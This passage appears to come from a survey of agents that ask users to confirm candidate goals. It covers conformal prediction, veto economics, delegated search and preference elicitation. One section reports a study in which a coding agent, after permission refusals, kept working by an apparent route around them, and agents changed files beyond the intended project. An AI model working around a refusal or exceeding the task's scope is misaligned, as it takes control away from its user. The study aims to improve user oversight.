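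Order also had an effect when Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5. The model favoured options D and E over A and B, whatever those options were. Because of this bias, KnowNo had to ask the user for help in 86% of the kitchen tasks instead of 67%, though it still chose correct plans 87% of the time.

The list can also leave out an option that the user might have preferred. In one kitchen task, the instruction was to put the soda in the drawer, and there were two drawers. The model was so confident about the top drawer that no other option made the list, and the robot did not ask, whereas STARS would have. The user did mean the top drawer, but the instruction did not say so, and Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the model's bias towards top drawers. A wrong guess of this kind would count towards the 15% of mistakes that the target allows.

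### Tasks with several steps

A separate 85% guarantee for each step would not be enough for a longer task. If the steps were independent, a robot with an 85% chance of getting each one right would complete a three-step task only 61% of the time. But each action changes what the robot faces next, so the steps aren't independent, which violates the assumption behind the calibration.

Ren and colleagues treat the whole sequence as one case. For each calibration sequence, they find the model's confidence in the right option at every step and keep the lowest value. They calculate a single threshold from these lowest values, and the robot applies it at every step. If the right option with the lowest confidence in a sequence makes the list, so do the right options at all the other steps. The user can therefore set a target for the whole task, even though the robot builds its lists one step at a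 time.

Sometimes several options are acceptable, for example when the user asks for a soda and would be happy with either of two brands. The calibration then uses the acceptable option the model is most confident in. The guarantee holds over several steps only if the user picks that same option, so the robot ranks the list by confidence and asks for the highest acceptable entry.

### How people do with lists

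The robot experiments assumed that the user always answered correctly. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested whether lists like these help real people. In a preregistered trial, 450 people each worked on one of three tasks: naming objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in Reddit comments, or classifying names in Wikipedia sentences. For each task, one group had no help, another always saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw a conformal list whose length varied with the model's confidence. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they contained the right answer about equally often.

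People with conformal lists were more accurate than people with three suggestions on all three tasks, with small to medium effects (0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations). They were also more accurate than people with no help. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal lists and 55.4% with three suggestions. People with conformal lists were faster than both other groups at classifying names, but there was no clear difference in speed on the other tasks.

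The benefit was largest when the list contained a single answer. In a follow-up with 50 more people, Cresswell and colleagues lengthened the average emotion list from 2.49 to 2.77 answers without changing the model or the target, and accuracy fell to 56.9%. People did about as well as before on lists of a given length, but fewer lists had only one answer. In another follow-up, a better image model greatly improved the results with conformal lists but helped only a little when people always got three suggestions.

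However, the model alone got 67.2% of the emotions right, more than people did with its help. It also beat the assisted groups at classifying names, though not at recognising objects. Cresswell and colleagues warn that the guarantee may not hold for every subgroup of cases, such as those that produce long lists.

Participants in that trial could ignore the list. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) compared a strict version, in which people had to choose from the list, with a lenient version, in which they could also select "Other" and then give any answer. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who sorted images into 16 categories. The strict version gave higher accuracy at every competitive setting of the list length, which suggests that people often chose an answer outside the list when they should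 have chosen from it.

Someone who must choose from the candidates shown has to give a wrong answer when the right one is missing, even if they know it. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) propose a way to limit how often this happens, and find that reducing this harm also reduces average accuracy.

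The case for strict lists is much weaker in a household. In the image task, the classifier was right 84.8% of the time and unaided people 76.0%, so keeping people close to the classifier's suggestions tended to help. But in a kitchen, the user knows best where they want the mug, so a user who rejects every option usually gives the agent information it lacks.

### Newer ways to set the length of a list

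Later work instead sets the list's length by how well people perform with it, so it does not have to assume that they choose perfectly. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game about containing a wildfire. At each turn, an AI agent scored the possible actions, and the player could choose only from those whose scores were close enough to the best. A search algorithm can find the most useful cut-off by trying different values with real players and focusing on those that lead to good results. Players with the restricted choices did about 30% better than unaided players and over 2% better than the AI agent.

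Other researchers have tried to reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) describes training a robot's language model to produce shorter conformal lists, which reduced how often it asked for help compared with earlier methods. Wang, He and Kantaros (2024), in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, adapt KnowNo to teams of robots. If each of four robots had ten possible actions, a joint list would have to cover 10,000 combinations. In their system, the robots instead choose in turn, each with its own list, so the user can see which robot needs help. The system asked for help less often than a version of KnowNo that treated the team as a single robot.

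An agent can also use the length of the list to choose a better question. In *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (Chan, Ge and colleagues, 2025), a language model asks the question predicted to leave the shortest list on average. In the guessing game Twenty Questions, this led to better guesses after fewer questions than previous methods. Such an agent might ask whether the mug is clean. A yes would rule out both the dishwasher and the sink, whereas rejecting one proposed goal rules out only that goal.

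*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists further extensions, including methods that identify whether a planner's uncertainty comes from ambiguity or difficulty. This helps the agent decide whether to ask the user, who can say which drawer they meant but may not be able to help with a hard plan. Work on web agents combines the uncertainty of single steps with that of the whole run.

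So far, these methods have had less effect in practice than in research. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) suggests this is because a prediction set is almost never what people ultimately want. They usually care about how errors affect later decisions, and a guarantee that the set contains the right answer does not control that directly.

### One proposal or a list

The trials by Cresswell and colleagues and by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez gave each person one complete list of options, which *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) describes as the usual arrangement in this research. The trials therefore don't show how well people would do answering yes or no to each option in turn, as in STARS. Some of the comparison between the two formats follows from simple arithmetic.

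The list in the earlier example had two options, with confidences of 0.55 and 0.25. If the first option really is right 55% of the time, a user who sees one option at a time stops after the first in 55% of cases and reads 1.45 options on average. A user who sees both at once always reads two. With five equally likely options, a user who sees them one at a time reads three on average but may have to answer five separate questions, while a user who sees the whole list reads all five but answers only once.

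Showing the options one at a time doesn't weaken KnowNo's guarantee, provided that the user judges each one correctly and the robot goes through the whole list. When several options are acceptable, it also makes the user's job easier. KnowNo requires the user to pick the highest-ranked acceptable option, and a user who sees them in ranked order does this by accepting the first acceptable one. The agent could therefore combine the two designs by using the conformal threshold to decide whether to ask and then proposing the top option.

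But a user who sees only one option can't compare it with the others. A user who hears "the mug is in the cupboard" may say yes without thinking about the door, while a list that also included "and the cupboard is closed" would draw attention to the difference. A list is also better when the options are about equally likely, as with the vague instructions that left KnowNo with more than two options on average. A single proposal works better when the first choice is usually right and the user can judge it without seeing the alternatives. For example, STARS users accepted 15 of the 16 proposals for the groceries, and a list would mostly have given them more to read.

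## What the user still controls

A user who only answers yes or no still decides some things about a task, and the agent, its language model and its designers decide the rest. STARS divides these decisions as follows.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| What the task and its subtasks are | The user |
| Which goals are available | The language model, which writes them, and the agent, which discards some |
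| The wording of a goal | The language model |
| Which goal comes first | The language model |
| When to ask | The designers, who have the agent ask about every new kind of object |
| Whether to accept a goal | The user |
| What the goal is after the user has rejected every proposal | The user |

STARS does not yet let users add context, such as which dishes are dirty, or undo a yes, though both would be useful. Kirk and colleagues supplied this kind of context themselves in their experiments and plan to let users add it. They describe no way to undo a yes, although the agent will act on it whenever it meets the same kind of object again.

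*AgentClick* (2026) describes a review page for agents that draft emails, plan work and run code. The user can edit a draft before approving it, and so controls the wording. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), the developer decides in advance which types of action need the user's approval. The agent always asks before uploading a file and never before scrolling a page. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask.

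The user can still reject a candidate. How much this makes up for the powers the user has lost depends on what happens after the rejection.

### A veto is worth as much as the fallback

Economists have studied the same structure in local votes on public spending. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a body, such as a school board, that proposes a budget which voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, they get a fallback fixed by law, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. The board wants to spend as much as possible and knows what the voters prefer, so it proposes the largest budget that at least half of them would choose over the fallback.

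The same reasoning works for a single user. Suppose the possible outcomes lie on a line, the user's ideal is 10, and every unit of distance from 10 is equally bad in either direction. A rejection leads to 4, which is 6 units away, so the user will accept anything from 4 to 16. A proposer that prefers 20 will offer 16, and the user will accept it. Because 16 is also 6 units from 10, the user ends up no better off than if they had used their veto.

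Now suppose the user can also state their own goal, and the effort of doing so is as bad for them as 2 units of distance. They then lose only 2 units by rejecting an offer, so they accept nothing above 12. In general, if the fallback is *d* units from the ideal and the effort of stating the goal is equivalent to *c* units, the highest offer the user will accept is 10 + min(*d*, *c*).

| What the user can do after a rejection | Offers the user accepts | What the proposer offers | User's loss |
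|---|---|---|---|
| Live with 0 | 0 to 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Live with 4 | 4 to 16 | 16 | 6 |
| Live with 4, or state the goal at a cost of 5 | 5 to 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Live with 7 | 7 to 13 | 13 | 3 |
| Live with 4, or state the goal at a cost of 2 | 8 to 12 | 12 | 2 |

The user has the same veto in every row, but the loss ranges from 10 units to 2. The fallback limits the proposer more than the veto does. In the last row, the user never has to state the goal, because the proposer knows that the user could.

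Romer and Rosenthal illustrate the effect with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve, although standard cost-benefit analysis suggests that the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the old one. They also find that most voters may be better off if the proposer can raise some tax without their approval, because a no vote then no longer leaves them with nothing.

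Some evidence for this comes from Oregon, where school districts put their budgets to a vote. Before 1987, the fallback if voters rejected a budget was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, it was at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this higher fallback sharply limited the districts' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

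The argument fits STARS less closely, because GPT-4 has no budget to enlarge and the agent asks it only for the most reasonable goal. But the argument requires only that the proposer consistently favour something different from what the user wants, which can happen without bad intent. Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024) point out in *Generative AI as Economic Agents* that developers usually train an AI adviser on how helpful its advice seems at the time, not on how things turn out. Such an adviser may favour convincing or new suggestions over a balanced account.

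The model also makes the proposer stronger than a real agent by assuming that it knows exactly what the user will accept and that there is only one vote. Romer and Rosenthal's *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979) covers uncertain turnout and repeated votes. A STARS agent doesn't know the user's ideal and makes up to five proposals, so the user can reject a mediocre goal and hope for a better one. The losses in the table are therefore upper limits. Whatever the agent favours, a user who judges each offer correctly never loses more than they would under the fallback.

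### What a user can secure by accepting or rejecting

The proposer in Romer and Rosenthal's model can offer any point on the line, but a STARS agent can offer only what its search has found, and the user doesn't see the rest. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) analyse this situation in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*. An agent draws *n* candidates at random and shows the user one of them. Each candidate has a value for the user and a possibly quite different value for the agent. If the user rejects the proposal, both get nothing.

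The user's best protection is to announce a minimum standard and stick to it. Kleinberg and Kleinberg set this threshold at the median of the best value among *n* candidates, so the best candidate beats it half the time. The user accepts any proposal above the threshold and rejects everything else. On average, this gives the user at least half the value they would get by seeing all *n* candidates and picking their favourite, however badly the agent's interests conflict with theirs.

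The proof is short if the values vary continuously. Call the threshold θ and the best of the *n* values M.

1. Half the time, at least one candidate beats θ. The agent then proposes one that does, because a rejected proposal earns it nothing. This is worth at least θ/2 to the user on average.
2. The user also gains whatever the proposal is worth above θ. If a given candidate beats θ, there is at least a one-half chance that no other candidate does, and the agent then has to propose that one. The user therefore collects at least half of the expected excess of every candidate, and so at least half of the expected excess of the best one.
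3. Together, these come to at least half of θ plus half of the expected excess of M over θ, which is at least half of the expected value of M.

For example, suppose there are six candidates whose values to the user are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 100. The best of the six is worth 86 on average. If the user accepts anything and the agent's preferences are the exact opposite of the user's, the agent proposes the worst candidate, which is worth 14 on average. The median value of the best candidate is 89, so a user who accepts only candidates worth at least 89 gets at least that much half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of at least 44.5.

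If the agent's values are unrelated to the user's, a slightly lower threshold guarantees the user about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best attainable value. If the user can also see how much the agent gains from a proposal, they can demand more when the agent gains more, and the guaranteed share approaches 74.5% as the number of candidates grows. *Delegated Stochastic Probing* (Bechtel and Dughmi, 2020) extends such guarantees to a large class of related search problems.

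Kleinberg and Kleinberg also show that the user gains nothing from a more elaborate exchange. Whatever the rules about what the agent may report and how the user responds, the same outcome can be reached by having the agent make one proposal and the user accept or reject it. Limiting the user to yes or no therefore does not, in principle, weaken confirmation, provided that the user has decided in advance which proposals to accept.

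That is a demanding condition, and the guarantee has several others:

- **Commitment.** The user has to reject a candidate worth 60 even when the alternative is nothing. If the agent expects them to give in, the threshold has no effect.
- **Knowledge of the search.** The user needs to know how many candidates the agent considered and how good they tend to be. A STARS user doesn't learn that the question about the mug came from a search with 13 goals.
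- **Correct judgement.** The user can tell what the proposal is worth to them.
- **Independent candidates.** The goals from a tree search share most of their wording, so they are not independent draws.

The user in this model also cannot find a solution without the agent, whereas a STARS user can, because they know where the mug goes. If stating the goal gets them 100, minus 20 for the effort, they can reject any candidate worth less than 80 and state the goal instead, so they always end up with at least 80. That is more than the average of 44.5 that the threshold secures in the worst case, and they never have to reject a candidate when the only alternative is nothing.

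Nobody appears to have applied either model to an agent that asks its user to confirm what it learns, so the models describe the structure of this arrangement but do not predict how people behave in it. Immorlica and colleagues come closest, with a sketch of delegated search in which the user knows what they want, the AI knows which options are feasible, and the user can veto the result. In their example, a user who misstates their preferences to steer the AI can end up worse off, because the user doesn't know which options exist.

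*ALIGN* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses delegation to improve the answers of language models, with a model in the user's place. Several models each submit one answer, and another model ranks them and picks the winner. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for the same total number of candidates, this can do at least as well as a single proposer if the proposers' preferences aren't opposed to those of the model that chooses. Competition also matters in Romer and Rosenthal's account, where the school board has power because only it can make a proposal.

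### Three ways out of a bad proposal

STARS, KnowNo and VAL give the user different fallbacks.

| System | When the fallback applies | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| STARS | After five rejections, or when the shortlist runs out | Describe the goal |
| KnowNo | When the robot's list lacks the right action | Supply the action if the list includes "an option not listed here"; otherwise, stop the robot |
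| VAL | Whenever VAL misreads an instruction | Correct the reading, or undo |

STARS has a strong fallback, which is to ask the user for the goal, but the user can't trigger it directly. Somebody who knows from the start where the mug goes may still have to say no five times before the agent asks. In the line example, these extra answers make stating the goal more work, so the user will accept worse candidates. Letting the user answer "no, it goes in the cupboard" at any point would remove the extra work.

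In KnowNo, the language model's confidence determines which fallback the user has. Ren and colleagues treat "an option not listed here" like any other option, so the user sees it only if the model's confidence in it is high enough. With a cut-off of 0.20, the user would not see it if the model's confidence were 0.12. If it is left out and none of the listed actions is right, the user can only halt the robot, which counts as a failed task. Halting the robot is like living with 4 in the line example, while supplying the action is like stating the goal.

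VAL is a task-learning agent designed to keep its knowledge open to inspection. Its user still decides what the task is and how to do it, because the candidates are interpretations of the user's own instructions. When a user types "turn the pot on after putting an onion in there", a language model splits the sentence into steps and puts them in order. It also matches each step to an action that VAL knows, picks the objects involved, and decides which of them could vary in future. VAL shows the user each of these interpretations, and the user can approve or correct it.

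*VAL* reports a study in which 12 experienced programmers taught the agent to make onion soup in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. They approved 93% of the ways it split up their instructions, 88% of its choices of object, and 81% of its decisions about what could vary. They approved 82% of its matches to known actions with GPT-3.5 and 97% with GPT-4. Nine participants got the agent through the whole task, two got as far as cooking the soup, and one completed no stage. Software crashes stopped two of the three who did not finish.

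Ten of the 12 also used an undo button, a median of six times. Each click returned the game and the agent's knowledge to their state at the previous question. Undo lets users reverse a wrong yes, whereas the other fallbacks help only users who notice the problem before accepting.

Zhou and MacLellan (2024), in *Improving Interface Design in Interactive Task Learning for Hierarchical Tasks*, found in their logs that users had often kept giving instructions before they noticed a mistake. These users then had to undo all the correct steps that came after the mistake to reach it. One participant who had taught a wrong sequence said it was hard to start again. Zhou and MacLellan propose a display of the learned task in which the user can delete a step or drag it elsewhere, but they had not yet tested it.

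Exercising this control meant answering an average of 45 confirmation requests per soup, and many participants complained that this was tedious. VAL's designers suggest asking more questions early in a lesson and relying on undo later. This makes sense given what Zhou and MacLellan found, since an early mistake has the most correct work after it.

The designers also tested a way to avoid some of the questions. The agent restates its reading of a step as a sentence, and a language model judges whether the sentence means the same as what the user typed. This check would have passed 79% of the matches that users approved and only 1% of those they rejected. They estimate that it could replace about four-fifths of the questions about matching. The user would then lose the chance to object to a wrong match that passed the check.

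### When the agent tries another route

Unlike the proposer in Romer and Rosenthal's model, a coding agent can sometimes change the fallback, because after a refusal it may look for another way to finish the job.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permissions they give to such agents and surveyed another 115. One interviewee was debugging with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a mode where it was supposed to ask for permission, and refused several of its requests. After a while, the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee felt that it had found a way around the refusals.

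Salerno and colleagues note that an agent that continues after a refusal has not necessarily broken a rule. The user would often want it to find another method, for example one that avoids reading sensitive files. But the interviewee could not tell whether the new method respected the limits they had tried to set. "No" might have meant that the agent should not take this one action, or that it should give up the whole approach. They distinguish forbidding an agent to read a password file from forbidding anything that requires the password.

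In the line example, suppose the user refuses 16 and the agent then reaches 15 by a route that needs no permission. The user has gained one unit by refusing. If the other route leads to 20, the user would have been better off accepting 16. A veto protects the user only if it also covers other routes to the same result. STARS avoids this problem with goals because it needs the user's approval before pursuing any goal it generates. If a rejected goal came back in a different form, the user would see it.

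Users can also approve more than they intend. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others as well. Another found extra files and an edited README after granting full permission. Neither agent had exceeded its permissions. Users set the task and the permissions separately, and these two had granted broader access than the task they described.

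Besides responding to individual requests, 69% of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions on permissions would interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it was working, and 51% set limits in advance, such as directories it may not touch. Many also wanted more control than they had, with 56% asking for finer limits on permissions or resources and 58% for a lasting record of what the agent did.

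They also considered whether they could reverse an action. About 69% were less likely to let an agent delete files, and the interviewee who had used Codex kept backups and preferred to do justified deletions personally. Salerno and colleagues recommend telling users in each permission request whether and how they can undo the action. In the line example, the user would then know how bad the outcome of a wrong yes could be.

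The study relies on what volunteers remembered and reported, and it cannot show how often agents work around a refusal. The account of the refused requests comes from one person, and the researchers dropped a survey question on unexpected behaviour because the fixed answers were too restrictive.

### Whether instruction was ever free

One could object that users have not lost much, because they could never choose goals freely. An agent that learns from instruction can do only what it understands, and its engineers decided what it would understand. *VAL* reproduces a lesson in which Rosie, the older agent that STARS builds on, asks a person teaching it tic-tac-toe for "the verb and parameter arguments" of an action, which few people could provide without training.

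VAL sometimes misinterpreted what people typed, even though it uses a language model to interpret it. When two participants began with "I want to teach you to", it looked for an action called "teach". Five participants sometimes wrote in a code-like style that they had partly picked up from VAL's own messages, and VAL often misinterpreted that too.

But these limits also apply to confirmation, since a STARS agent discards any goal that its parser cannot interpret. Under instruction, the user can pick any goal that the agent understands, whereas confirmation limits them to the goals that the agent proposes, unless they use the fallback.

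Poor language understanding also weakens the fallback. Suppose the user's ideal is 10, but the closest goal the agent can understand is 9. Stating that goal takes 2 units of effort and leaves the user 1 unit from the ideal, so they will now accept anything up to 13 instead of 12. If the agent cannot understand any useful goal, the fallback is 4 again, and they will accept anything up to 16. An agent that understood its users better would therefore give them more control over its proposals, even if they rarely had to instruct it.

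## What the agent learns from a yes or a no

The user's yes or no determines what the agent does with the current candidate, and the agent also learns something from the answer that it can use later. How much it can learn depends on how uncertain it was before asking and on what the user would have got by answering differently.

### How much information an answer contains

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin, and a yes or a no can remove at most that much. If the candidates have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the total uncertainty is

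H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose an agent has six candidates, exactly one of which the user wants, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. The uncertainty is about 2.06 bits, so the agent needs slightly more than two answers on average to find the right one. If it proposes the candidates from most to least probable, it asks one question in 50% of cases, two in 20%, three in 10%, four in 10% and five in the other 10%. It never needs a sixth question, because after five rejections only one candidate is left. The average is

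(1 × 0.5) + (2 × 0.2) + (3 × 0.1) + (4 × 0.1) + (5 × 0.1) = 2.1 questions

For these probabilities, no other series of yes-or-no questions has a lower average. But the result depends on a good ranking.

| Order of the proposals | Average number of questions |
|---|---|
| Most probable first | 2.1 |
| Most probable candidate third, the others in order | 2.8 |
| Random | 3.3 |
| Most probable candidate last, the others in order | 3.65 |
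| Least probable first | 4.35 |

In the worst order, the user has only a 5% chance of wanting the first candidate. The agent is already 95% sure the answer will be no, so it expects to learn only 0.29 bits from it.

The agent learns just as little from an answer when it can be nearly sure of a yes. In the tests by Kirk and colleagues, the user accepted 35 of 51 proposals in the kitchen and 15 of 16 for the groceries. At those rates, an answer contains at most 0.90 bits on average in the kitchen and 0.34 bits for the groceries. The agent therefore has less to learn from each answer when its candidates are better. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests. An answer therefore contains at most 0.96 bits on average for a plan and 0.19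 bits for a permission request.

Mistakes reduce these amounts further. If a user answers wrongly one time in ten, an evenly balanced question yields 0.53 bits instead of 1. If the user is wrong one time in five, it yields 0.28 bits.

When no candidate stands out, an agent can need fewer questions if it asks about a property that several candidates share. With eight equally likely candidates, proposing them one at a time takes 4.4 questions on average, but questions that each rule out half of them take three. *ProCompNav* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a simulated robot that has to find a particular object, such as one cabinet in a building with several. The robot first collects about five candidates, then asks about a property that only some of them have, such as having a television on top. It found the target in 23.7% of trials after an average of 2.2 questions, compared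 with 17.5% after 4.1 questions for a version that asked open questions about each candidate. Success was low for both mainly because the robots often never came across the target.

Kwon and colleagues used a language model as the user in those trials, but they also tested the question formats on 20 people. All 20 preferred yes-or-no questions, which took them a median of 2.69 seconds to answer, compared with 9.25 seconds for open questions.

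The method is sensitive to wrong answers. Success fell to 17.1% when the researchers reversed 20% of the answers, but only to 21.2% when the simulated user answered "I don't know" 20% of the time. A wrong answer can remove the target from the candidates, and the robot cannot restore it. Some questions also lack a clear right answer, such as whether a shade counts as light brown.

A question yields nothing if the user ignores it. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) therefore accounts for both a question's expected information and the chance of a reply, which it estimates from how often people answered earlier questions with the same number of options. For example, an answer to a question with four equally likely options provides two bits. If only 40% of people answer, the question yields 0.8 bits on average, less than an evenly balanced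 yes-or-no question that nearly everyone answers.

### What a yes means

A STARS agent stops asking as soon as the user accepts a goal, so a yes means that the goal is acceptable, not that it is the best one. For five of the kitchen objects, including the mug on the counter, Kirk and colleagues count either the sink or the dishwasher as correct. A user who slightly prefers the dishwasher but doesn't mind the sink would say yes to whichever the agent proposes first, and the agent would keep that goal without learning about the preference. When several goals are acceptable, the agent remembers the one that the language model ranked highest.

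A no can be equally hard to interpret. Suppose the agent proposes the goal of having the mug in the cupboard, and the user says no because the goal doesn't include anything about the cupboard door. The agent removes that goal from the list but doesn't learn that the cupboard was the right place, so it could propose the dishwasher next.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a way to work out what an answer means. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options and assume that people usually, but not always, choose the better ones. The probability of choosing option *c* is

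P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where the sum covers every option *c′* in the set. Here *r* is the value to the person of the behaviour that an option leads to, and β describes how reliably they pick the better option. An agent that knows the options can reason backwards from the choice to the person's preferences.

For a yes-or-no question, a yes leads to the proposed goal, but it is less obvious what a no leads to. Jeon and colleagues point to studies showing that people reward or punish a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations. They therefore treat a punishment as a choice of the behaviour the person had expected. With STARS, a user who says no can expect another proposal or, eventually, having to describe the goal. If the proposal has value *v* and the user expects value *w* from saying no, then

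P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(v − w)))

For example, suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the user likes a proposal (*v* = 3) or merely tolerates it (*v* = 1). The table shows what the agent should believe after each answer if β is 1.

| What the user expects after a no | Chance of a yes if the user likes it | Chance of a yes if the user tolerates it | Belief that the user likes it, after a yes | Same belief, after a no |
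|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having to type a long description (*w* = −3) | 99.8% | 98.2% | 50% | 12% |
| A mediocre alternative (*w* = 1) | 88% | 50% | 64% | 19% |
| A good alternative (*w* = 3) | 50% | 12% | 81% | 36% |

If rejecting a candidate leaves the user with a poor fallback, such as having to type a lot, they will accept almost anything, so the agent learns very little from a yes. A no is rare in that situation, but it is strong evidence that the candidate is bad.

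The agent can also be wrong about what the user expected. If it assumes the user was waiting for a good alternative when they were really avoiding typing, a yes will raise its belief from 50% to 81% when it should stay at 50%. Jeon and colleagues warn that this risk arises whenever a robot has to guess which options a person had in mind.

A shortlist avoids some of the guessing because the agent knows which options it showed, but the agent learns only about the differences between them. In one of Jeon and colleagues' examples, a person compares two routes to the same destination, one of which crosses a rug. The agent learns something about the rug from the choice but nothing about the destination. Similarly, when a user picks "the mug is in the cupboard and the cupboard is closed" over "the mug is in the cupboard", the agent learns their preference about the door, but they may not want the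 mug in the cupboard at all.

### Rules that single answers miss

Many preferences are general rules, which are hard to convey by accepting or rejecting goals for single objects. Three sentences of context (23 words in total) about dirty dishes, empty containers and non-perishable food raised the STARS agent's unaided completion of the kitchen task from 77.5% to 92.5%.

Going by Kirk and colleagues' list of kitchen objects, the rule about dirty dishes applies to at least five objects, and the rules about empty containers and non-perishable food apply to four each. An agent that only confirms goals must ask about all 13 separately. After the user agrees that a mug on the counter should go in the dishwasher, the agent still has to ask about the plate next to it, because it has learned only about mugs on counters, not that things on counters are dirty.

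An agent could try to work out the rule from several answers. Kirk and colleagues mention one system, TidyBot, which uses a language model to summarise a few of the user's answers as general preferences. But the same answers can fit more than one rule. If a mug, a plate and a glass from the counter all go in the dishwasher, the rule could be that dishes on the counter go there, or that everything on the counter does. In this kitchen, the second rule would be wrong about the corkscrew, which goes straight into a drawer.

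Rules stated in words have unclear cases too. A paper plate on the table is arguably a dirty dish, but it belongs in the garbage. Yes-or-no questions about individual objects are a good way to find such exceptions, so stating a few rules and then confirming goals should work better than either method alone.

### Open questions and yes-or-no questions

A yes-or-no question can be about a general preference as well as a specific candidate. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared three kinds of question: open questions ("What hobbies or activities do you enjoy?"), yes-or-no questions about general preferences ("Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?"), and questions about specific examples, such as whether the person would read a particular article. GPT-4 interviewed people for up to five minutes, using one of these kinds,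 about which articles they liked to read, when it was ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Other participants wrote down their preferences without an interview. GPT-4 then predicted how each person would judge new cases.

The study had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each method and topic. Yes-or-no questions about general preferences led to better predictions than the written descriptions on all three topics, although the difference on moral questions could have been due to chance. Participants generally found the interviews less mentally demanding than writing a description, especially when they answered yes-or-no questions or judged examples. Open questions worked particularly well for recommending articles, where they clearly beat the older method of having people label ready-made examples.

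These results don't show that a bare yes or no is enough, because participants could add to their answers, and many did. One participant, when asked about unusual email addresses, wanted to allow subdomains and underscores but not plus signs. That reply contains several rules, whereas a STARS agent would get one word. The general questions are also more like the three sentences of context than like a proposed goal for a mug.

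Questions about examples come closest to confirming candidates. They were most useful for email addresses, where they were the only kind of question that clearly improved on predictions made without any information about the person. Some participants did not know their own rules very well. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu". People may therefore recognise an acceptable case more reliably than they can describe what makes it acceptable, which is a reason to show them candidates.

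A later paper from an overlapping group suggests that the best kind of question also depends on how the agent uses the answers. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) compared open questions with choices between two options. When a language model predicted the person's preferences from the answers, open questions worked far better. But their own system, which keeps an explicit estimate of the person's preferences and of its uncertainty, made better predictions from choices between two options than the language model did from open answers. It also asked more useful questions, because it could ask where its estimate was most uncertain. STARS keeps no such estimate, and it would also struggle to use an open answer because its parser can handle only a limited range of sentences.

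Newer models still have trouble finding out what a user wants through conversation. Dai, He and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*. (A POMDP is a mathematical model of decisions in which some relevant facts are hidden.) A simulated user began with a vague request, such as wanting something to keep a child busy, and the model could ask questions for up to 15 turns. It then ranked 15 possible tasks, one of which was correct. On average, the models ranked the correct task first 22% of the time for shopping, 28% for professional work and 32% for computer tasks, compared with about 7% for guessing.

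Some models hardly asked anything. GPT-5.4 stopped after an average of 1 to 2.5 turns, depending on the type of task. But longer conversations did not guarantee success. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B took at least six turns and still identified only 16% of the products. Dai and colleagues ran the models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and stronger models have come out since, so the best systems may now do better.

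The researchers also had 50 people take the assistant's place for a set of five products, starting from somewhat clearer requests. The participants found the right product 48% of the time, compared with about 25% for the median model and 37% for the best one. With so few sessions, the gap between people and the best model could be due to chance. When the models read the conversations that people had conducted, the median model also reached about 50%, which shows that the models could interpret the answers but had not asked the right questions.

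Confirmation would have avoided much of this difficulty. The models did not see the 15 tasks during the conversation. An agent that had the list could propose the tasks one by one and would need at most 14 questions, provided that the user recognised the right one. In practice, an agent rarely has a list that it knows contains the right answer. The broad search in STARS is meant to produce one.

### How a suggestion changes the answer

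A proposal can change a user's judgement, though the examples so far have assumed that users know what they want and that a proposal only helps them express it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to label excerpts from recorded conversations. The main set came from discussions in New York about health and vaccination, with 20 possible labels such as "not wanting to get the virus". Some participants worked without help, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or another language model and could ignore them.

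For each excerpt, the researchers kept the labels that at least three of five people had chosen. Without suggestions, these groups chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, they chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. The share of labels that all five people chose rose from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted the suggested labels in advance. Suggestions made people more confident but not faster.

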